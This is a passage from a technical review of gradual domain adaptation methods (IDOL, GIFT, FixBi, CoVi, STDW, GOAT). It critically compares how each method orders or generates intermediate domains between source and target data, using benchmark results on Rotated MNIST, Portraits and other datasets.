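The main reason is that there is little to gain. The source classifier already labels three out of four target photographs correctly, and the best result in the table is only 10.5 points higher, compared with a 61-point gap on Rotated MNIST. Since the classifier starts out mostly right on the target, it is presumably mostly right on the decades in between, so even a random group of photographs gets decent pseudo-labels and teaches it something. A random group of rotated digits contains every angle from 5 to 55 degrees, and a classifier that gets fewer than a third of the target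 digits right will mislabel a large share of the group.

A second experiment fits this account. Chen and Chao kept 30% of the intermediate images in their correct order and then added more images at random positions. The added images raised accuracy on Portraits but lowered it on Rotated MNIST. When IDOL assigned the positions instead, accuracy rose steadily on both datasets as more images were added.

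The known order on Portraits is also a less reliable reference than the angles are. The positions that IDOL recovered have a correlation of 0.727 with the year of the photograph, so the year accounts for only about half of the variation in position (0.727² ≈ 0.53). Yet the refined order produced a better classifier than the years did, with 85.5% accuracy against 83.8%. Accuracy on the target also rose steadily along the refined order, but fluctuated from step to step along the years. Chen and Chao suggest that hairstyles, glasses and the curve of smiles did not change strictly with the year, and that even within one year some students looked more old-fashioned than others. On this view, IDOL sorts the photographs by appearance, which is what the classifier uses.

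I would treat that as a hypothesis, and so do they.

The refinement stage picks examples that leave earlier predictions intact, so steady progress along the refined order is partly a result of that selection and would not by itself prove that the order is more accurate.

Sorting by appearance could easily sort by class as well, leaving some domains short of one digit or one gender. To measure this, Chen and Chao divided the size of the largest class in each domain by the size of the smallest, where 1.0 would be perfect balance. Refinement lowered the average ratio from 1.33 to 1.23 on Rotated MNIST and from 1.27 to 1.25 on Portraits. They also ran IDOL ten times with different random seeds and recorded which domain each image landed in. The average variance was 1.12 on Rotated MNIST and 0.147 on Portraits. On Rotated MNIST, this means a typical image moved by about one place in a sequence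 of nearly twenty. With only a quarter of the data, the variances were 1.35 and 0.136. The order is therefore repeatable, though it could still be wrong in the same way each time.

### Pools that do not fit neatly between source and target

IDOL assumes that the pool of unsorted data lies between the source and the target. Chen and Chao point out that if the task runs from 0 to 60 degrees but the pool also contains digits rotated by 70 degrees, IDOL may well include them.

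The manifold score cannot distinguish a digit rotated past the target range from one rotated short of it, because it combines the distances to the source and target into a single number. Suppose distances in the compressed feature space are proportional to differences in angle, with the source at 0 to 5 degrees and the target at 55 to 60. A digit at 70 degrees is 10 degrees from the nearest target digit and 65 from the nearest source digit, a ratio of 0.15. A digit at about 48 degrees has the same ratio.

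To test the effect of such outliers, Chen and Chao widened the intermediate domains of Rotated MNIST to cover everything from −30 to 90 degrees. Gradual self-training along this sequence reached 77.0% accuracy, about 11 points less than without the outliers. Refinement raised this to 81.3%, recovering less than half of the loss.

A path that loops back on itself would be worse. Suppose the two clusters on a circle again start with class A at 0 degrees and class B at 180, but now turn by 240 degrees, so that class A ends at 240 and class B at 60. After the first 60 degrees, class A is at 60 and class B at 240, so the unlabelled data look exactly like the target. Any score based on similarity to the target will put these examples at the end of the sequence. Self-training will then reach the apparent target after only 60 degrees and reverse every target label, even though each step was small.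 Time stamps would prevent this mistake, but an unsorted pool has none. The problem doesn't arise in Rotated MNIST because its rotation stops at 60 degrees.

In Chen and Chao's experiments, the pool closest to a naturally messy one comes from a task with photographs of objects. The source is CIFAR10 and the target is STL, both collections of small labelled pictures. STL also includes an extra unlabelled set drawn from ImageNet, a much larger image collection. This set was not designed to lie between CIFAR10 and STL, and some of its objects belong to none of the classes in the task. Chen and Chao discarded the 80% of it on which the classifier was least confident and sorted the rest into two intermediate domains.

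| Method, CIFAR10 to STL | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Source classifier, no adaptation | 76.6% |
| Self-training on the target (better of two learning rates) | 75.1% |
| Self-training on target and extra data together | 61.1% |
| Gradual self-training, ordered by confidence | 77.1% |
| Gradual self-training, ordered by IDOL | 78.1% |

Using the extra data carelessly lowered performance by 15 points, while sorting them gave a gain of 1.5 points over doing nothing. The gain over a simple confidence order is 1 point, with margins of error of 0.4 and 0.5. This suggests that IDOL does little harm on bad data, but it is weak evidence that the method finds a path from source to target in them. The confidence filter had already removed most of the bad data before the sorting.

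### Sorting whole domains

Sometimes the examples come in groups, such as one batch per hospital or per machine, and only the order of the groups is unknown. Sorting groups is much easier than sorting individual examples, because averaging over a group cancels most of the noise in the individual scores. When Chen and Chao shuffled the predefined domains and sorted them by average score, they recovered the original order perfectly.

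Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Continuous Domain Adaptation with Multi-Path Transfer Curriculum*, order candidate domains without training a discriminator. They compute each one's Wasserstein distance from the source, discard any that are farther away than the target, and arrange the rest from nearest to farthest. They then move the labelled source examples through this sequence by optimal transport and train a classifier on the transported examples.

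Their justification is an error bound that grows with the total length of the path. Suppose there are two intermediate domains, *I*₁ and *I*₂, and the better order visits *I*₁ first. The lengths of the two possible paths are

$$W(S,I_1)+W(I_1,I_2)+W(I_2,T) \quad\text{and}\quad W(S,I_2)+W(I_2,I_1)+W(I_1,T)$$

The middle terms are equal, so if *I*₁ is closer to the source than *I*₂ is, and *I*₂ is closer to the target than *I*₁ is, the path that visits *I*₁ first is shorter and has the tighter bound. The argument is correct but needs both conditions, and the sorting rule uses only distances from the source.

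On the circle, this difference can make self-training fail. Suppose the clusters turn by 150 degrees. Measured on unlabelled data, the target is then only 0.52 from the source, because each target cluster is 30 degrees from the source cluster of the other class. Every intermediate domain with a turn between 30 and 150 degrees is farther from the source than that, so the rule discards all of them. The remaining path has short steps up to 30 degrees and then a single jump of 120 degrees, which reverses every label. Discarding distant domains is a sensible way to remove outliers only when distance from the source keeps growing along the true path.

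Liu and colleagues tested their method on Rotated MNIST, battery capacity, and brain scans from an Alzheimer's study. For the scans, the source domain covers patients aged 50 to 70, and the other domains are six age bands from 70 to 92. They report that accuracy improved by up to 54.1% on the scans and squared error fell by up to 94.7% on the batteries. The method also compares two transport paths to limit accumulated error, so these figures do not show how much the ordering contributed.

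Ranking by distance from the source is older than IDOL. *Open Compound Domain Adaptation* (2019) ranks individual target examples by their average distance to the source and adds them to training in stages, nearest first. It measures distance in a feature space trained to exclude class information, which reduces the risk of sorting images by what they depict. The network is trained to produce similar features in both domains, rather than with pseudo-labels from stage to stage.

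The opposite approach is to trust the recorded order completely. *Continuously Indexed Domain Adaptation* (Wang, He and Katabi, 2020) treats a known quantity such as a patient's age as a distance between domains, and trains a discriminator to predict that number instead of the domain's name. The method needs an index that measures how similar two domains are for the task. The 0.727 correlation on Portraits is a reason to check that the index does this, even when the dates are accurate.

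### Ordering in recent work

Recent methods still mostly assume that the order is given. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) starts from a sequence of domains that changes smoothly from source to target, and shifts the emphasis of training along it. In *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Heidarizadeh, Awad and colleagues develop a theory for controlling pseudo-label errors as they pass along a sequence that must also exist beforehand.

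*Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) relies even more heavily on the order. It gives domain *i* of *T* the coordinate *i*/*T* and feeds this number into the network that moves data from one domain to the next. A misplaced domain would therefore have the wrong coordinate in training, and the network would treat unevenly spaced domains as evenly spaced. Huang and colleagues describe the order as a way to split a large shift into smaller ones, not as additional supervision. The order contains no class labels, but it raised accuracy on Rotated MNIST by 48 points in Chen and Chao's experiments, so it is not a minor assumption.

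*Pave Your Own Path* deals with graphs, meaning data made of nodes and the links between them, and does not assume a given path. It measures the discrepancy between graphs with the fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which accounts for both node features and links, and derives an error bound proportional to the length of the path. The same distance could in principle sort a collection of real graphs, but the paper uses it to construct intermediate graphs.

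None of the ordering experiments above used a large model. Chen and Chao used a network with three convolutional layers for digits and portraits, and a 20-layer network for CIFAR10. Liu and colleagues extracted features from the brain scans with a larger pretrained network, but reduced them to 16 numbers per image before computing distances. The discriminator should scale well because it is an ordinary classifier and can run on features that a large model has already computed. The refinement stage is harder to scale because it differentiates through twenty training steps of the adapting model.

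Better test data would help as much as bigger models. Chen and Chao suggest recordings from self-driving cars, which shift with both time and place. Researchers could sort the recordings without using their dates and locations, then use those to check the recovered order against the real one.

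## Can stepping stones be made by mixing source and target?

When there are no intermediate data to sort, the simplest substitute is a weighted average of source and target examples. These mixtures have helped classifiers adapt to several artificial shifts. On natural shifts, they have produced accuracy about one percentage point higher or lower than repeated self-training on the target alone.

The idea of a path between two datasets is older than gradual self-training. In 2011, Gopalan, Li and Chellappa represented the source and target each by the subspace of the feature space spanned by its main directions of variation. They moved from the source subspace to the target subspace in steps, projected the data onto several subspaces along the way, and trained a classifier on the projections. In 2012, Gong, Shi, Sha and Grauman used the whole continuous path instead of a few steps, which gave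 the geodesic flow kernel, the similarity measure that Dardeno and colleagues used for their bridges. Both methods change how existing examples are represented without creating new ones.

### How GIFT builds its steps

GIFT, short for "gradual interpolation of features toward target", does create new examples. Samira Abnar and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild* for problems in which the in-between data are absent. If *z*ₛ is the feature vector of a source example and *z*ₜ that of a target example, the mixed example is

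$$\hat z = (1-\lambda)\,z_s + \lambda\,z_t$$

The mixed example equals the source example at λ = 0 and the target example at λ = 1. GIFT raises λ from 0 to 1 during training, so the training data move from the source domain to the target domain.

It uses two copies of the network, a teacher that supplies labels and a student that learns from them. Both start as the classifier trained on the source. Each training step then goes as follows:

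1. Draw a batch of source examples and a batch of target examples, and compute their features.
2. Let the teacher predict a pseudo-label for each target example.
3. Pair source examples with target examples.
4. Mix each pair with the current λ.
5. Let the teacher label the mixed features.
6. Rank the mixed features by the teacher's confidence, measured as the gap between its highest and lowest output scores, and keep only a fixed top share.
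7. Train the student on the ones that remain.

After a set number of steps, the student becomes the new teacher, λ goes up by one increment, and the cycle repeats. The mixing happens at the raw input, the first convolution and the layer after it. The method uses the true source labels only for pairing. Abnar and colleagues also leave out ordinary training on source data during adaptation, because one classifier may be unable to fit both domains.

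Three ways of pairing source and target examples were compared. Fully random pairing did worse than the other two. The second method uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast approximate method for optimal transport, to find pairs whose combined feature distance and label disagreement is low. The third pairs examples at random within the same (pseudo-)label. The last two gave similar results, so random pairing within labels, which takes less compute, would do in practice, though the published figures use the Sinkhorn matching.

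Pairing by pseudo-label repeats the source classifier's mistakes. On the circle with source classes at 0 and 180 degrees and a turn of 120 degrees, GIFT would pair each target class with source points of the other class. It would then move those source points the short way round, in small steps, to the wrong target class. Raising λ gradually does not prevent this, because every mixed point along this route gets a confident label.

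The confidence filter can help if the classifier is right about most of the target. Suppose that target class A is spread evenly over the angles from 60 to 100 degrees, and class B over those from 240 to 280. The source classifier divides the circle along its north–south line, so it mislabels the quarter of each class that lies past that line. Suppose each target point is then averaged with the source point of its predicted class. Each midpoint lies on the same side of the line as its target point, so the teacher gives it the same label, right or wrong. But the midpoints with wrong labels are closer to the line than those made from target points at 60 to 80 or 240 to 260 degrees. If the filter keeps the more confident half, only correct labels remain. The boundary with the widest margin between the remaining points runs from 130 to 310 degrees, and it classifies the whole target correctly.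 Without the filter, the boundary would stay where it was.

### GIFT against repeated self-training

The natural alternative to GIFT is repeated self-training, which needs no mixing. It runs several rounds of self-training on the target data, each time keeping only the examples the model labels most confidently. Abnar and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR10 photographs, training on one part of the images and altering another part to make the target. In the rotation test, they rotated source images by 0–5 degrees and target images by 55–60 degrees. In the translation test, they moved target images sideways by a random amount, on a scale where 100% means half the image width. In the blurring test, they blurred target images at a single strength.

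The table gives accuracy after 1,000 and 500 training steps. GIFT had 20 rounds in both cases, while repeated self-training had 5 rounds for 1,000 steps and 2 for 500.

| Target | No adaptation | Self-training once | Repeated, 1,000 steps | GIFT, 1,000 steps | Repeated, 500 steps | GIFT, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated 55–60° | 38.0% | 40.6% | 39.6% | 43.6% | 40.8% | 41.8% |
| Scaled | 55.9% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 61.5% | 57.3% | 67.7% |
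| Translated 0–100% | 55.1% | 67.6% | 80.8% | 85.9% | 62.9% | 83.5% |
| Translated 50–100% | 26.2% | 42.1% | 65.8% | 72.9% | 47.7% | 83.2% |
| Blurred | 35.1% | 35.5% | 31.1% | 54.5% | 35.5% | 52.1% |

GIFT is ahead in every row. After 1,000 steps its lead is largest for blur, where it scores 19 points above the unadapted classifier and repeated self-training ends below that classifier. After 500 steps its lead is largest for images translated by 50–100%, where it beats repeated self-training by 35.5 points. The figures come without margins of error, however. Oddly, GIFT was more accurate after 500 steps than after 1,000, by 6 points on scaled images and 10 points on images translated by 50–100%. Either GIFT is sensitive to settings that changed between the two experiments, or single runs vary by that much. In both cases, its 4-point lead on rotated images is too small to rely on.

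In other experiments, with the total training time fixed, more rounds helped both GIFT and repeated self-training up to a point, after which repeated self-training got worse quickly while GIFT levelled off. Abnar's team also tested a version of GIFT that presented the mixtures for all values of λ at once. Extra rounds helped it much less than they helped the gradual version, so GIFT benefits partly from the order of the mixtures, not just from the extra training data they provide.

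### Why the gain nearly vanishes on natural shifts

Abnar and colleagues then tested four datasets with natural shifts. Office-31 contains pictures of 31 kinds of office objects, with Amazon product photos as the source and webcam photos as the target. FMoW contains satellite images from different years, in 62 categories of building and land use. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, with some hospitals as the source and another as the target. ImageNet-R shifts from ordinary photographs to drawings and other artistic renderings. For each dataset, they took the best of several starting models, some of which had already been trained with unlabelled target data, and applied self-training, repeated self-training or GIFT to it.

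| | Office-31 | FMoW | Camelyon17 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best starting model | 75.0% | 52.5% | 93.4% | 38.5% |
| Self-training once | 77.2% | 53.0% | 96.2% | 41.7% |
| Repeated self-training | 77.1% | 53.9% | 96.6% | 44.8% |
| GIFT | 76.1% | 53.9% | 97.3% | 46.2% |

Compared with repeated self-training, GIFT loses 1 point, ties, and gains 0.7 and 1.4 points.

Their explanation is that a varied target already contains stepping stones. Some target images differ little from the source and others a lot. The classifier is more confident about the images closer to the source, so the confidence filter selects them first, and each round prepares the classifier for somewhat harder images. They call this an implicit curriculum. The spread-out target on the circle works this way. Filtered self-training on the target alone keeps the points at 60 to 80 and 240 to 260 degrees, which have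 correct labels. The new boundary classifies the rest correctly, so mixing adds nothing.

They checked the explanation on the translated images, where the amount of shift is known. During repeated self-training, accuracy and confidence rose first on slightly translated images and later on heavily translated ones. The comparisons at 1,000 steps also fit the explanation. GIFT leads by 5 points when the target includes all translations from 0 to 100%, by 7 when translations start at 50%, and by 23 for blur, where all target images are blurred equally.

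Other results fit less well. The rotated target covers only five degrees and is far from the source, so it offers hardly any easy examples and mixing should help a great deal. It helps by only 4 points or 1, probably because averaging images doesn't produce intermediate rotations, as the doubled digits showed earlier. Averaging suits blur better, since a sharp image averaged with its blurred copy is a less blurred image, but even there the match is only rough because GIFT pairs different images. Confidence also doesn't always follow the amount of shift, as Chen and Chao's weak results with confidence ordering showed.

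Nobody measured whether the four natural datasets contained the easy images. The explanation is plausible for them, but so is the simpler one that the straight line between two photographs' early features is largely unrelated to how webcam shots differ from product pictures.

### Mixing whole images

Two methods for standard domain adaptation mix images at the pixel level and put more effort into using the mixtures well.

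*FixBi* (Na, Jung and colleagues, 2020) trains two networks on mixtures of source and target images, one with 70% source and 30% target and the other with the reverse. Each mixture's label combines the source image's true label and the target image's pseudo-label in the same proportions. The first network therefore has more reliable labels, and the second trains on images closer to the target. After a warm-up, each network's confident predictions on target images become pseudo-labels for the other, while a network that is unsure about an image learns to lower the probability of its own first choice. A further loss term trains the two to agree on half-and-half mixtures. In the Amazon-to-webcam task, mutual teaching raised the two networks' accuracy from 86.3% and 86.0% to 89.3% and 90.1%, but it barely changed the accuracy of networks trained on random proportions. Too much target can greatly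 reduce accuracy. When the second network's target share varied at random between 50% and 100%, its accuracy without mutual teaching was 29.6%, which Na and colleagues attribute to wrong target labels.

*Contrastive Vicinal Space for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Na, Han and colleagues, 2021) introduces CoVi, a method based on the observation that, before adaptation, a network often gives a mixture the source image's class even when the target image makes up more than half of it. For each pair of images, a small helper network predicts the tipping point, the proportion at which the classifier is least certain, and the classifier trains on the mixture at that proportion. Just to either side of the tipping point, the two most likely classes should be the same two in opposite order, so CoVi trains the classifier on each side with the swapped predictions from the other. Further towards the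 target, it mixes one target image with small amounts of two different source images and requires the same label for both mixtures. On Office-31, training at the tipping point raised average accuracy from 86.5% to 90.4%, and each of the other two parts added 0.7 points. After adaptation, the tipping point was close to 50%.

CoVi scored slightly higher than FixBi on all three benchmarks they share: 91.8% against 91.4% on Office-31, 73.1% against 72.7% on Office-Home (objects in art, clip art, product pictures and photographs), and 88.5% against 87.2% on VisDA (computer-made images to real ones). Neither method adapts through a sequence of domains, so these scores are better evidence for mixing source and target during training than for adapting gradually. But the tipping point matters for a gradual method too. If the imbalance also holds for pairs from the same class, equal increments of λ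 are not equal steps for the classifier. Most of the early mixtures would look like source data to it, and the shift would come in the last few.

### Mixing while the test data arrive

In test-time adaptation, a deployed classifier adapts to unlabelled data arriving in batches. Marsden, Döbler and Yang brought intermediate domains into this setting with their method GTTA. One version mixes source images with incoming test images. Another restyles source images to look like the test images while keeping their content, and so their label, the same. Restyling avoids the overlaid images that averaging produces, but it can only imitate shifts in appearance. Both versions need stored source images after deployment, while some rival methods do not.

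*Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* compares the mixing version of GTTA with other methods on images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, fog and motion blur, at the highest of five severity levels. With ten classes, the error rate was 43.5% for the unadapted classifier, 15.6% for GTTA and 16.2% for CoTTA, the best of the other test-time methods. With a hundred classes, the rates were 46.4%, 28.9% and 32.5%, respectively. The mixtures seem to help here, but the comparison can't separate their effect from that of the rest of GTTA.

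### Moving the weight instead of the data

The method that this comparison was meant to promote, STDW ("self-training with dynamic weighting"), leaves the data as they are. For two neighbouring domains it computes a loss on each and moves the weight from one to the other. With θ for the current parameters, θ′ for the new ones, and *f̂*(*x*; θ) for the current model's hard pseudo-label, STDW minimises

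$$(1-\varrho)\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim S_{t-1}}\big[\ell(f(x;\theta'),\hat f(x;\theta))\big] \;+\; \varrho\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim S_t}\big[\ell(f(x;\theta'),\hat f(x;\theta))\big]$$

The weight ϱ starts at 0, where only the earlier domain counts, and rises to 1, where only the later one does, in increments of 1/*s*, where *s* is the number of adaptation steps. At each value of ϱ, the model trains on batches from both domains and predicts new pseudo-labels for each batch just before learning from it, whereas ordinary gradual self-training labels a whole domain at once. When ϱ reaches 1, the method moves on to the next pair of domains. If no intermediate domains exist, the only pair is the source and the target.

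In that case the loss has a simple interpretation. Giving the target loss a weight of ϱ is the same, on average, as training on a dataset in which a share ϱ of the examples comes from the target:

$$(1-\varrho)\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}[\ell] + \varrho\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim T}[\ell] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim (1-\varrho)S+\varrho T}[\ell]$$

Kumar and colleagues tried this by gradually swapping in target digits, and gained only half a point over direct self-training. Reweighting can still stabilize training, because the source part of the loss limits how far the classifier moves as it begins to learn from target pseudo-labels, but the weights alone are unlikely to produce a large gain.

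The results with source and target only, averaged over five runs, show a small one.

| Adaptation steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 81.5% | 82.8% | 81.7% | 82.0% | 83.6% |
| Color-Shift MNIST | 86.2% | 96.5% | 87.2% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Portraits | 83.7% | 84.4% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| Cover Type | 69.7% | 70.0% | 70.5% | 71.2% | 71.8% |

From zero to four steps, accuracy rises by 2.1 points on Rotated MNIST, where the margins of error range from 1.2 to 6.4 points. It rises by 0.4, 1.4 and 2.1 points on the other datasets. The 96.5% in the second row is probably a misprint for 86.5%, since another publication of the same figures marks 87.2% as the best in that row.

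Accuracy is already 81.5% at zero steps, whereas self-training directly on the target reached 50.3% on the same 45-degree rotation in the experiments of He and colleagues. About 30 points therefore come from something other than the shifting weights, such as the network, the relabelling of every batch or another part of the training. According to the text accompanying the results, the zero-step column shows adversarial training alone (making source and target features hard to tell apart), without flow matching. Neither technique appears in the loss or the listed algorithm, so it is unclear what the baseline contains.

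A separate ablation on source and target gives better evidence about the schedule. After four steps on Rotated MNIST, an evenly rising ϱ reached 88.1%, random values in rising order 85.7%, random values in any order 86.1%, and a constant 0.5 84.1%. On Portraits, the four schedules finished within 1.2 points of each other. A rising weight seems to beat a constant one on Rotated MNIST, but the same method in the same setting scores 88.1% in this experiment and 83.6% in the table above, a gap larger than any difference between the schedules.

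The second publication is Wang and Huang (2025), in *GDO* (gradual domain osmosis). It uses the same central loss as STDW, with the weight written as λ instead of ϱ. Wang and Huang describe three additions: a term that encourages a wide margin on the next batch, a term that keeps the new predictions close to the old ones, and separate update schedules for the feature extractor (every batch) and the final classifier (once per domain). The printed algorithm contains no λ, and parts of the text call the method SWAT. The accuracies for 0 to 4 steps match STDW's exactly on all four datasets, including the margins of error. Wang and Huang also co-wrote STDW, so the two publications count as one experiment.

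Both give 97.6% accuracy on Rotated MNIST as their headline result, well above all the earlier methods they list. That run used four real intermediate domains, and with just one, accuracy is already 95.9% before any adaptation steps.

The same thing happens on the damaged images. STDW beats GTTA there, with error rates of 15.5% on ten classes and 25.8% on a hundred, when it can use images at milder levels of damage as intermediate domains. With only the undamaged source and the heavily damaged target, its error rates rise to 19.0% and 32.0%, both higher than GTTA's with mixtures.

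## What does optimal transport add to mixing?

Optimal transport adds a rule for choosing which source example to mix with which target example. The rule minimizes the total movement from source to target, and the averaging then works as in GIFT. In an experiment on Rotated MNIST, examples generated from random pairs gave almost no gain over generating nothing, while examples generated from the transport pairs raised accuracy by nearly nine percentage points.

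### Why theory favours the shortest path

The case for optimal transport starts from the error bound of Wang and colleagues, which He and colleagues later used to design an algorithm:

$$\varepsilon_T(h_T) \le \varepsilon_0(h_0) + O\Big(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt n}\Big) + \tilde O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\Big), \qquad W_p(\mu_0,\mu_T)\;\le\; W_p(\mu_0,\mu_1)+\dots+W_p(\mu_{T-1},\mu_T) = T\Delta$$

Here εₜ(*h*) is the average loss of classifier *h* on domain *t*, μₜ is that domain's distribution, *n* is the number of unlabelled examples per domain, and Δ is the average Wasserstein distance between neighbouring domains. *O* hides constants, and *Õ* also hides logarithms. *T*Δ is the total length of the path, *T*/√*n* is the estimation error that builds up with each round of pseudo-labelling, and the last term falls as the classifier trains on more data along the way. Each step adds to the error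 in this bound, whereas each step multiplies it in the older bound of Kumar and colleagues, which therefore grows exponentially with *T*.

The inequality on the right holds because a path through intermediate domains cannot be shorter than the direct distance from source to target. The two are equal exactly when the domains lie in order along the Wasserstein geodesic, the shortest path between the source and target distributions. To build this path, we need the optimal transport plan, a table of how much mass goes from each source point to each target point. Each piece of mass then moves in a straight line to its destination at constant speed.

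This argument supports a choice of path, but it gives little reason to place intermediate domains along it. Adding them doesn't change the geodesic's length, so *T*Δ stays the same, and all the other terms except the source error shrink towards zero as *n* grows. With plenty of data, the bound is therefore no better with intermediate domains than without them. He and colleagues derive a formula for the best number of steps, but, constants and logarithms aside, it amounts to taking the fewest steps that a chosen cap on step length allows, and the bound doesn't determine that cap.

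The margin argument of Kumar and colleagues is still the reason for short steps. The last term of the bound also fits generated data poorly, because it assumes *n* fresh examples in every domain, whereas generated points all come from the same source and target examples.

### A four-point example

Suppose the source has one point of class A at (0, 0) and one of class B at (0, 2), and the unlabelled target has points at (4, 1) and (4, 3). The true shift moved both source points 4 to the right and 1 up. The source and target points can be paired one to one in two ways.

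| Pairing | A's partner | B's partner | Average squared distance | Midpoint of A | Midpoint of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | (4, 1) | (4, 3) | 17 | (2, 0.5) | (2, 2.5) |
| Crossed | (4, 3) | (4, 1) | 21 | (2, 1.5) | (2, 1.5) |

The source classifier with the widest margin is a horizontal line at height 1. The first target point lies on that line, so direct self-training can only label it arbitrarily. The optimal midpoints are at heights 0.5 and 2.5, on the correct sides of the line. Self-training on them raises the boundary to 1.5, so the target points at heights 1 and 3 both get the right label.

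The crossed pairing puts both midpoints at the same place, above the old boundary, so both get the label B, and no other classifier could tell them apart either. With *p* = 2, the two steps of this path add up to √21, about 4.58, compared with √17, about 4.12, for the geodesic. A path can therefore be only 11% longer than the shortest one and still lose all the class information.

Mixing every source point equally with every target point would give four midpoints, including the two useless ones at (2, 1.5). Least-cost pairing avoids them here because both points moved in the same direction by the same amount. But on the circle, the same rule reversed every class once the turn exceeded 90 degrees.

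### How GOAT builds the path

GOAT (Generative Gradual Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport), a method from He and colleagues, builds the geodesic in a feature space and then runs ordinary gradual self-training along it.

1. **Encode.** Train a network on the source labels, and self-train it along any natural domains. Freeze its first two convolutional layers and use them to turn the *m* source images and *n* target images into feature vectors *z*₀ᵢ and *z*ₜⱼ.
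2. **Find the transport plan.** With *c* as the cost of moving one point to another, such as the squared distance, solve

$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_{\gamma \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\, c(z_{0i}, z_{Tj}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \gamma_{ij} = \frac1m, \qquad \sum_i \gamma_{ij} = \frac1n$$

3. **Place the points.** For each intermediate step *t* and each non-zero entry γᵢⱼ of the plan, add the following point to domain *t*, with weight γᵢⱼ:

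$$z = \frac{T-t}{T}\, z_{0i} + \frac{t}{T}\, z_{Tj}$$

4. **Self-train.** Adapt the layers above the encoder to each domain in turn, leaving out the 10% of examples on which the classifier is least confident.

The constraints in step 2 make every source point send out all its mass and every target point receive its full share. Because the cost and the constraints are linear in γ, the problem is a linear program that standard solvers can solve exactly. If natural intermediate domains exist, GOAT treats each neighbouring pair of domains as a source and target and generates further domains between them.

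GOAT's pairing uses no labels, whereas GIFT's matching penalizes label disagreement. Each generated point starts from a source example with a known label, but GOAT ignores that label and uses the current classifier's prediction instead. A wrong partner in the transport plan therefore doesn't automatically produce a wrong label, though the classifier may still give one.

Computing an exact optimal transport plan between two sets of *n* points takes time roughly proportional to *n*³ log *n*, so doubling *n* makes it take slightly more than eight times as long. The plan is sparse, with at most *m* + *n* − 1 non-zero entries for *m* points at one end and *n* at the other. With 50,000 images at each end, each generated domain has at most 99,999 points.

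For larger datasets, He and colleagues suggest adding λ Σ γᵢⱼ log γᵢⱼ to the cost, which favours spreading the mass over many partners. This entropy-regularised problem takes time roughly proportional to *n*², but nearly every entry of the plan is non-zero. With 50,000 images at each end, the plan has 2.5 billion entries, and GOAT would generate a point for nearly every one of them in each intermediate domain.

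The four-point example shows what the extra term does. Solving the regularised problem by hand, the ratio of mass on the right partners to mass on the wrong ones is

$$e^{4/\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, the plan has two entries of about 0.491 and two of about 0.009, so it is almost the exact solution. With λ = 4, 27% of the mass goes to the wrong partners. As λ grows further, the plan approaches an equal mixture of all pairs, and the advantage of transport disappears.

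GOAT restores sparsity with a cutoff. One version sets tiny entries to zero, which at λ = 1 would remove exactly the two wrong entries in the example. The other transfers the source labels through the plan, so that each target point receives a share of every class, and drops the target points for which no class clearly dominates. He and colleagues say that well-chosen cutoffs have no noticeable effect on performance, but they give no figures. Their published accuracies come from the exact solver.

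### Which part of GOAT does the work

He and colleagues tested two of GOAT's choices on Rotated MNIST with a 45-degree rotation. They placed two natural domains between the source and target, which left three gaps, and generated four domains in each gap. In this setting, the generated domains raised accuracy from 61.6% (±2.1 points) to 70.3% (±2.4 points).

The first test compared raw pixels with the output of each of the four convolutional layers as the feature space. The second layer gave the highest accuracy, and accuracy fell in the deeper layers. Raw pixels did much worse than the second layer, as expected from the doubled digits.

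The fall has at least two plausible causes. Deeper layers arrange images more by the class the network predicts, so a misclassified digit may be paired with one from the wrong class. GOAT also freezes every layer up to the chosen one, which leaves fewer layers to adapt. The experiment changes both at once, so we can't tell which matters more. There is no standard feature space either. *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses GOAT's official code as a baseline but runs it on features that UMAP has compressed to eight dimensions, so its GOAT results are not directly comparable with those in the original experiments.

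The second test kept the averaging but replaced the transport plan with random pairs, weighted either randomly (the "random" plan) or equally (the "uniform" plan). Neither did noticeably better than the 61.6% of plain gradual self-training. The optimal plan did much better than both and came close to an oracle plan that pairs each digit with its own rotated copy.

The ablation of GOAT is the best evidence that transport adds something to mixing, because all four plans generate the same number of points in the same way. With ten digits, about nine in ten random pairs join two different digits, and the average of a 3 and an 8 is not very useful as training data for either class. But with GIFT, random pairs within each pseudo-label did about as well as transport-based pairs. The ablation of GOAT did not test such pairs, so much of transport's advantage may come from matching classes rather than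 individual images.

In this benchmark, every digit has an exact counterpart, and with two natural domains that counterpart is only 15 degrees away. In Portraits, nobody photographed in the 1920s has a counterpart in the 2010s. Optimal transport will still pair the photographs to minimize the total transport cost, but there is no correct pairing to recover.

### GOAT against CoVi

He and colleagues also compared GOAT with CoVi, which trains on mixtures at the classifier's tipping point. They used the same small network and training recipe for both methods and applied CoVi to each pair of neighbouring domains in turn. The table gives target accuracy, averaged over five runs.

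| Natural domains | Rotated MNIST, CoVi | Rotated MNIST, GOAT | Color-Shift MNIST, CoVi | Color-Shift MNIST, GOAT | Portraits, CoVi | Portraits, GOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.4% | 48.5% | 40.0% | 79.1% | 73.7% | 74.2% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 57.1% | 59.4% | 85.3% | 75.3% | 76.8% |
| 2 | 64.2% | 70.3% | 77.6% | 90.3% | 79.8% | 79.9% |
| 3 | 71.4% | 74.4% | 86.4% | 90.4% | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| 4 | 80.7% | 86.4% | 90.9% | 91.3% | 83.1% | 83.6% |

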